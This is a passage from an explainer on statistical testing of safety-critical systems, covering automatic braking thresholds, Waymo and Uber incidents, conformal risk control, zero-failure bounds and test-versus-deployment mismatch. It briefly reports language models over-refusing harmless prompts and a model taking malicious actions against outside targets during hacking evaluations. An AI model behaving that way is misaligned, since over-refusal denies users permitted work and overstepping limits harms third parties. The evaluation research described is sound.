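| 5.94 | 5.7% | 1 | 0.07 |

Without a system, there would be one serious injury per emergency. The lowest threshold is therefore far worse than having no system, even though it misses almost nobody.

The highest threshold causes the fewest injuries in total, but there are reasons to keep separate limits rather than just minimise the total. The choice of threshold affects who gets hurt. Raising it from 5.20 to 5.94 makes the system nearly six times as likely to miss a pedestrian, while most of the benefit goes to people in the cars behind. The total also depends on the guess that one false braking in 100 causes a serious injury. If the real figure were one in 10,000, the threshold of 5.20 would be better. Separate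 limits depend on such guesses too, but an assessor can check each limit against its own count of failures, and a designer can't use a fall in one error to hide a rise in the other.

No threshold meets both limits. The limit on misses requires a threshold of at most 5.20, and the limit on false braking requires at least 5.94. A better detector could meet both if it moved the centre of the emergency scores from 7.53 to about 8.27. Engineers could also narrow the operating conditions, add a second kind of sensor, or make the car wait for several images to agree. Waiting for three images takes up to 0.3 seconds, which is all the time allowed for the camera and software. It also helps less than it would if errors in the three images were independent, because a shadow that looks like a person in one image usually looks like one in the next.

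A delay in braking contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car while pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict Herzberg's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. To avoid false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The operator was not watching the road. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

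In the braking example, a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 22.5 m during a one-second pause on top of the 0.5-second reaction time, so it would reach the pedestrian before it began to slow down.

A software update to Waymo's driverless taxis led to a similar trade, though nobody moved a threshold. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the cause. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. A feature meant to prevent a wrong action (blocking the bus)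 therefore caused a missed action (failing to stay stopped).

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Its cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Stopping for a school bus is a response to a demand, so the failure rate should be measured as the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on, rather than per mile.

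Waymo finished installing a fix for school-bus violations in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

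### What the US braking rule tests

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires tests for both missed braking and unneeded braking. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the US federal regulations, requires a car to brake for a pedestrian dummy without touching it. The dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and in one test a child-sized dummy steps out from behind parked cars. The tests are run at speeds up to 65 km/h, some of them in the dark.

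The tests for false braking are much narrower. The car drives at 80 km/h in daylight over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking in either test. The magazine Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre friction, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

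Manufacturers objected that two scenes are a poor measure of false braking on real roads, and one industry group argued that a car could be programmed to pass any particular test. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and kept them as a minimum. It had considered requiring cars to record each time they automatically braked hard. Volkswagen argued that judging whether the car was right to brake would usually require camera images, which most current cars can't store. If so, manufacturers will also struggle to count how often cars in use brake falsely.

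Neither half of the rule limits a failure rate. A false-braking test lasts about five seconds, or 50 decisions. Unless the steel plate or the parked cars make false braking more likely, a system that produces 72 false brakings per emergency has about one chance in 200,000 of braking falsely during the run. A system that misses 5.7% of emergencies would pass all ten of ten independent pedestrian runs more than half the time, even though NHTSA requires a car to pass every run and allows no repeats after a failure.

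Carmakers also argued that the strict pedestrian and collision tests would cause more false braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). They are right for a given detector, since passing more of the required tests means lowering its threshold for braking. The industry as a whole could avoid the increase if detectors improve enough before the deadline.

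That deadline is still 1 September 2029 for large manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The change is only a proposal, despite the press release's title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. NHTSA says 2025 model-year cars still have trouble at high speed and in low light, and it is asking for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

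### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who picks the threshold that worked best on recorded data tends to be too optimistic about how well it will work in future, because the choice partly fits chance patterns in that data. Three statistical methods correct for this.

Neyman-Pearson classification limits the more serious error and then makes the other error as small as possible. In the version that Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li published in 2018, a developer sorts the detector's scores on recorded emergencies and sets the threshold at one of the lowest. With 299 emergencies, the developer would have to use the lowest score, which leaves a chance of at most $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%, that the true miss rate is above 1%. With more recordings, the developer can ignore a few of the lowest scores, which raises the threshold and reduces false braking.

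Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a guarantee about the average instead. Let $\lambda$ measure how cautious the system is, so that a higher $\lambda$ means a lower braking threshold, and let $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ recorded emergencies that the car misses at that setting. The developer picks the least cautious setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

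With $\alpha$ = 1% and 999 recorded emergencies, the car may miss at most nine of them. This limit guarantees that the probability of missing the next emergency, averaged over all the recordings the developer might have collected, is at most $\alpha$.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the cases are equally likely to come in any order. The next emergency is then equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. If the developer could see all 1,000 and chose a setting that missed at most ten, the chance of missing the next one would be at most 1%. The developer sees only 999, so the extra term $1/(n+1)$ counts the unseen emergency as a miss. This makes the setting at least as cautious as the one the developer would have chosen after seeing all 1,000.

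Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of growths in the gut, where a miss is a part of the growth that the model fails to mark. They set $\alpha$ at 10%, used 1,000 images to choose the setting and 781 to check it, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have been above 10%. That is consistent with a guarantee about the average, but a regulator approving one particular car might prefer a Neyman-Pearson guarantee. This needs more data, whereas conformal risk control can work with 99 emergencies if the car misses none of them.

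Conformal risk control also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. That holds for missed emergencies but not for a loss that includes false braking. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Their simplest fix assigns each setting the highest loss of any setting at least as cautious. This doesn't help the braking system, because the most cautious setting brakes all the time. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) allows any loss and several settings at once, provided that the method for choosing them meets a formal stability condition. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem for systems that choose actions.

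The original method can also leave a conflict between two limits undetected. It requires the most cautious setting to meet the limit, a condition that *NL2RCtrl* (2026) repeats when it applies the method to controllers. A car that always brakes never fails to brake for a person, so the method always finds a setting that meets the limit on misses, no matter how often the car then brakes when it shouldn't.

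Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues introduced in 2021, can handle both limits together. The developer lists candidate thresholds and starts by assuming that each one breaks at least one limit. For each threshold and limit, the developer calculates how likely results at least this good would be if the threshold broke that limit. A threshold passes only if the larger of its two probabilities is no higher than a cutoff, which is lowered to account for the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence overall, the simplest correction sets the cutoff at 0.0005. The developer can then use any threshold that passes, and with 95% confidence all of them meet both limits.

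If no threshold passes, either none meets both limits, as in the table above, or the developer has too little data to show that one does. The method doesn't distinguish between these two cases, and false-braking rates near $10^{-9}$ require a very large amount of data.

All three guarantees also require the recordings to resemble future driving. Learn then Test and Neyman-Pearson classification usually assume independent cases from a fixed distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Successive video images are nearly identical, so a developer can't count 720 million images as 720 million independent cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not even be exchangeable. A software update can also break exchangeability. After Waymo changed how its cars predicted other road users, a threshold chosen with the old predictor would have had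 no guarantee with the new one.

### Handing the decision over

A system that is unsure can decline to decide and pass the question to a person. This can reduce both errors on the cases it keeps, but handovers have a cost of their own. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when declining is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the probability that there is a real emergency, and count a missed emergency as 1 unit of harm, a false braking as 1/100 and a handover as $h$. Not braking then has an expected harm of $q$, and braking has an expected harm of $(1-q)/100$. Handing over is best only if

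$$h < q \quad \text{and} \quad h < \frac{1-q}{100}$$

Both conditions can hold only if $h$ is below 1/101, so a handover has to do less harm than a false braking. That isn't possible for emergency braking, because no driver can take over and brake within half a second, and a handover would amount to a missed emergency. Gentle braking is a better third option, since the specification permits up to 0.25 g on a clear road. If the pedestrian is further away, the car can slow gently for a second while it checks. With the half-second reaction time, it needs about 32 m to stop, compared with 37.5 m if it had kept its speed during the check.

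A person who has time to answer may still answer wrongly. In January 2026, after Waymo's fix, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car had correctly decided to stop, and handing the decision to a person led to a missed action.

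Handovers therefore need a limit too. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first sets how many cases the system must accept and then bounds the error on those. Without the first step, a developer could meet any error limit by having the system decline every hard case. Even a low handover rate can be impractical. A car that makes ten decisions a second and declines 1% of them would hand over control every ten seconds on average.

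When a language model is meant to refuse dangerous requests, refusing a harmless one is a wrong action and answering a dangerous one is a missed action. The test *XSTest* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them.

More recent figures from ordinary use are far lower. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that its filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported that a successor refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Even at that rate, if one request in 100,000 were dangerous, the system would wrongly refuse about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That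 is close to the braking system's 72 but easier to accept, because a person whose harmless question is refused can usually rephrase it or look elsewhere.

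## How many tests a claimed failure rate requires

To confirm either limit on the braking system, a tester has to run the system many times and count the failures. Any failure increases the number of tests needed to support the claim, so the minimum is the number needed when none fail.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, and that the demands are independent. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is 5%, a tester who has seen $n$ passes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, because a worse system would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series. Solving for $n$ gives

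$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. For 99% confidence, $\ln 0.01$ is about $-4.6$, so $n$ is about $4.6/p$. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%.

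If one test fails, the claim may still be true, but the tester needs more passes to support it. The 5% now has to cover the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \approx \frac{4.7}{p}$$

| Claimed limit | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed emergency in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,400 |
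| One false braking in 20,000 hours | 60,000 hours | 92,000 hours | 95,000 hours |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

The tester has to choose the column before testing starts. Someone who plans 299 emergencies, sees one miss and carries on to 473 has given the system two chances to pass. A car that misses 1% of emergencies would pass that procedure 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

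A system also has to fail much less often than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. A car that misses one emergency in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss. Even a car that misses one in 1,000 has about a one-in-four chance of failing the series.

Encountering 299 emergencies on real roads would take about six million hours of driving, since one arises every 20,000 hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would need nearly seven years. A team could stage them all on a test track in a few weeks, but the results would apply to real roads only if the staged emergencies resemble real ones. Staging doesn't help with false braking, because that limit covers ordinary driving. However, 100 cars driving day and night would complete the required 60,000 hours in 25 days.

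The bound also depends on what counts as a test. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a company that wants to run a safety function on an operating system with $10^8$ failure-free hours. Level 3 of IEC 61508 allows up to $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, which takes $3 \times 10^7$ hours to confirm at 95%. The company has three times that many hours, but the calculation assumes that the chance of failing in the next second is the same however long the system has been running. An operating system's internal state changes as it runs, and at some moments it may be microseconds from an inevitable failure. Ladkin suggests that a whole run from start-up to shutdown is a more plausible unit, and $10^8$ hours may contain far fewer runs. Reactor protection software that returns to the same starting state after each demand fits the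 assumption much better.

Ladkin also requires that the testers detect every failure, including those that something else hides. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian before the automatic system needs to act, the log doesn't show whether the system would have responded.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a probability of $10^{-9}$ of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Even then they would know little, because a system twice as bad has a 14% chance of lasting that long. The zero-failure bound requires three times as many hours for 95% confidence,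 which comes to 342 years with 10,000 copies, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. (Their target is ten times stricter than the usual airliner limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour. That would take 34 years with 10,000 copies.)

Such a strict limit is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies roughly $10^8$ flying hours, so by retirement the whole fleet would have flown about a thirtieth of the hours needed to confirm the limit.

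Developers normally repair faults as testing reveals them. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the improvement after each repair and extrapolates to the current version, so developers don't have to test that version from the beginning. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, five repairs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%, roughly a fourfold improvement each time. To meet the ten-hour target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on at most 2.8 inputs in $10^{15}$. If the fourfold trend continued, the developers would reach that rate after removing 23 faults. But the last of those faults would appear only once in about $10^{14}$ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. With the model, developers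 don't have to confirm the final failure rate by testing, but they still have to find the last fault, which is nearly as hard.

Butler and Finelli found an exception in systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the ten-hour target is as follows:

| Inputs in real use | Testing time |
|---|---|
| Ten per second | 1.14 million years |
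| One per minute | 1,900 years |
| One per hour | 32 years |
| One per day | 1.3 years |
| One per month | 16 days |

A slow system has fewer chances to fail in ten hours, so it can meet the target with a higher failure rate per input. Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing per input and someone has to judge whether each answer is right.

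Braking for pedestrians is slow in this sense, with one demand in 20,000 hours. If a simulated emergency takes five seconds to run, one computer can run 299 of them in 25 minutes. The car can brake falsely ten times a second, and testing the limit of one false braking in 20,000 hours is feasible only because that limit is modest by aviation standards.

### What a failure-free period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command-and-control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and a reliability growth model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures, the program had run for 74,364 units, and the model's estimate was 1,054. The estimated mean time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold while the total running time rose almost twelvefold.

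Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. As testing goes on, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

So how much does a long failure-free run tell us? The zero-failure bound doesn't answer this directly. Ladkin describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but strictly that requires an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test. Littlewood and Strigini make the assumption explicit. Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose that an assessor starts with no reason to favour any value over another. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives $\lambda$ the probability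 density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives another $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the density gives

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t = t_0$, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. To be 95% sure that it will survive some period, the assessor must have watched it run without failure for 19 times as long. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be only $10^{-9}$, $t_0$ has to be $10^{10}$ hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

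An assessor who already has good reasons to trust the system can claim more, but then most of the claim comes from those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the assessor wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. Proofs can supply some of that belief. A developer's past successes can too, but they add less than one might expect. If a method has produced a good enough system in each of $n$ projects, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 90% after eight successes.

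Littlewood and Strigini looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Computers had become so cheap that engineers could run huge numbers of simulated tests, which weakened the objection that testing would take too long. The main doubts were now whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the program checking the results could recognise a wrong one. Requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in $10^9$ demands, compared with once in $10^7$ for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

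They also corrected a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, often $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand, below which no claimed failure rate could be justified. They thought it would be absurd to apply one limit to both a few lines of reactor code and a national air traffic control system. How low a failure rate testing can support depends on the system and on what people are willing to spend.

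### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, did the same calculation for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so the equivalent figures are 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

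These figures are minimums, and answering other reasonable questions would take many more miles. If the cars were about as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If they were only 5% safer, the developer would need 215 billion miles.

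In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) called RAND's estimate that the 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly", because it assumes only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. The criticism of the time estimate is fair, but the required mileage stays the same, and the larger fleet would expose the public to 100,000 cars whose safety nobody has yet established. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, defended RAND's conclusion but thought the calculation unrealistic for a different reason, which is that no developer puts a car on the road without some prior grounds for confidence.

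In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Strigini and colleagues work out how such grounds change the required mileage. The assessor starts with a stated confidence that the developers met a particular engineering goal. As the claimed death rate approaches that goal, the required mileage grows without limit, but the extra mileage that a single death adds stays below a fixed ceiling.

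Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's easiest case. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, except for expected deaths, which are based on the national rate for 2024. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives that rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles.

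| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3.3 | no separate figure |

Chance cannot plausibly explain Waymo's lower numbers of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. The same is true of serious-injury crashes, even though Waymo had only three. With three observed, the true average over this distance could plausibly be as high as eight, which would still be 86% below 58.

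For deaths, however, Waymo itself says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. The serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, so at most about three of the crashes it compares were fatal. Human drivers would cause roughly three over the same distance. Even no fatal crashes would be barely enough to show an improvement, because at the 2024 national rate that takes 250 million miles without a death, or 395 million with one. The comparison is also rough, since the national rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

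There is also little data for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have about a 15% chance of having none.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, though outsiders can check much of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and was published in a peer-reviewed journal when the total was 56.7 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, note that US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the official data alone. To their knowledge, only Waymo had released both.

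The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to The Drive. Waymo's own estimate is 82%. The rate for all the crashes the institute counted was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. TechSpot attributes the Austin result to limited mileage, because Waymo was still testing there.

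Waymo's total also covers many software releases, so it describes the average car in the fleet over several years. A developer who wanted a bound for the newest release alone could use only the miles driven since that release. Waymo says that splitting the data this way would reduce its statistical power.

### Ways to need fewer tests

An old idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in $10^{12}$. Three million inputs are enough to test each version, but testing the voted system for that rate would take about $10^{12}$. At one input per second, the voted system's calculated failure rate is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about $10^{-2}$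 per hour.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same problem arises if the braking system adds a radar to its camera. If each sensor misses one emergency in ten, the two together miss one in 100 only if their misses are independent, and a child who steps out from behind a parked van is hidden from both until that moment.

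Importance sampling is safer because it measures the failure rate of the whole system. The tester picks the dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and then corrects for having done so. If situation $x$ has probability $Q(x)$ in real use and $Q'(x)$ in the test, the tester counts each failure as $Q(x)/Q'(x)$ of a failure:

$$p = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) = \sum_{x \in F} Q'(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{Q'(x)}$$

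Suppose that in 1% of emergencies the pedestrian wears dark clothes at night, and that the car fails to detect half of these people and nobody else. The miss rate is then 0.5%. A tester who samples emergencies as they naturally occur needs 19,900 of them to estimate this rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. If half the tests instead involve dark clothes at night, each miss counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a miss, and 300 tests give the same precision.

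The reduction in tests depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose the car also misses everyone in a wheelchair, and that this accounts for another 0.6% of emergencies. The true miss rate is then 1.1%, which is above the limit. But a tester who has concentrated on dark clothes has about a 40% chance of meeting no wheelchair users in 300 tests. In that case, the tester would report a miss rate of about 0.5% with a small margin of error. The tester also has to know $Q$, and an error in how often people cross the road at night directly affects the estimated miss rate.

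Reported savings vary widely, partly because researchers use different baselines. In 2017 Ding Zhao and colleagues simulated other cars cutting in front of an automated one, with driver behaviour based on recordings from Michigan. They estimated that a mile of their accelerated test was equivalent to 2,000 to 20,000 miles of ordinary driving. Much of that gain comes from skipping the miles in which nobody cuts in. In 2018 Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues found that importance sampling was only 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling of the same simulated highway scenario.

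A simulator can also make the surrounding traffic more dangerous than real traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers only on the rare moments when a crash was possible. They then had these drivers drive dangerously around the car under test, and weighted the results as in importance sampling. Their tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than tests with naturally behaving traffic. At that rate, RAND's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. The estimate is valid only if the simulated drivers, sensors and roads behave like real ones, so the tester needs evidence that they do.

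A simulation of dangerous scenarios gives no failure rate without the weighting. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about human drivers' crashes, but the sample can't include crashes that only a computer would cause.

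The problem is larger for language models, because a developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. If 10,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the zero-failure bound limits the rate to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about 300,000 dangerous answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, describes a way to learn more from each test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a researcher can estimate how likely a request is to produce a dangerous answer even if it has never done so. This probability is negligible for most requests and much higher for a few. The researchers found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, and they extended that trend to larger numbers of requests. Their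 forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the data and that later users send the same mix of requests, which is not true of people who deliberately search for requests that produce dangerous answers.

Other methods sometimes do better than extrapolation. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular rare words, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these words even once. Extrapolating from the model's internal values did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the word, did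 better still. Both methods relied on an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which a developer has in an experiment like this one but not for the inputs the public will send.

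## When test results fail to predict behaviour in use

The zero-failure bound is a theorem. If a system passes 30,000 tests and then fails far more often than once in 10,000 demands, either the tester was unlucky or one of the theorem's assumptions was false. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list what an assessor has to establish first:

- Inputs in use follow the same distribution as inputs in the tests.
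- Each outcome is independent of earlier outcomes.
- The testers notice every failure.

Two more assumptions usually go unstated: that nobody is searching for inputs that make the system fail, and that the system behaves in use as it does in a test.

### The wrong mix of situations

Suppose the braking car misses 0.4% of emergencies by day and 3% at night, and the tester stages 5% of the test emergencies at night. If 40% of real emergencies happen at night, the miss rates are

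$$\text{in tests: } 0.95 \times 0.4\% + 0.05 \times 3\% = 0.53\%$$

$$\text{in use: } 0.60 \times 0.4\% + 0.40 \times 3\% = 1.44\%$$

The car is well within its 1% limit on the test track but well outside it on the road. More tests with the same mix would only make the tester more certain of the 0.53% figure. The tester needs to know the profile only accurately enough to tell whether fewer than 23% of emergencies happen at night, because the car meets the limit only below that share. It fails whether the true share is 35% or 45%.

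The error shows up when someone compares recordings from real use with the test set, situation by situation. To repair it, testers can keep separate results for each situation and reweight them. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a version that continues after release. It estimates the failure rate in each class of inputs as $1/(t+2)$ after $t$ failure-free tests, weights each class by how often it occurs, and updates the weights as the environment changes. With 285 passes by day and 15 at night, the estimated miss rate is 0.6% for the tester's mix and 2.6% for the real one. Another 80 failure-free tests at night would bring it back to 0.6%. (The car in this example would probably not manage that, because at a 3% miss rate it has only a 9% chance of passing 80 in a row.)

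Reweighting works only for classes that somebody has defined. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that disables the safety function. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the records exactly. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when they switched on a GPS jammer. Anyone who had believed the developer would have had no reason to test the program with and without GPS.

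*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact profile until the software is on the market. A well-known example of a program performing worse in deployment is one from Epic, a maker of medical-records software, that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Part of the drop may come from a different definition of sepsis rather than from different patients.

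OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the language model Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was out of bounds, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who always included that instruction would measure a rate of 0.4% and miss the 12% rate that users would face if they left it out.

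### Tests that repeat each other

A tester can reach 30,000 simulated emergencies by writing 1,500 scenarios and running 20 variants of each, with small changes to the pedestrian's speed or clothing. If the results of any two variants of a scenario have correlation $\rho$, and each scenario has $m$ variants, then $n$ tests are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{30{,}000}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} \approx 2{,}900$$

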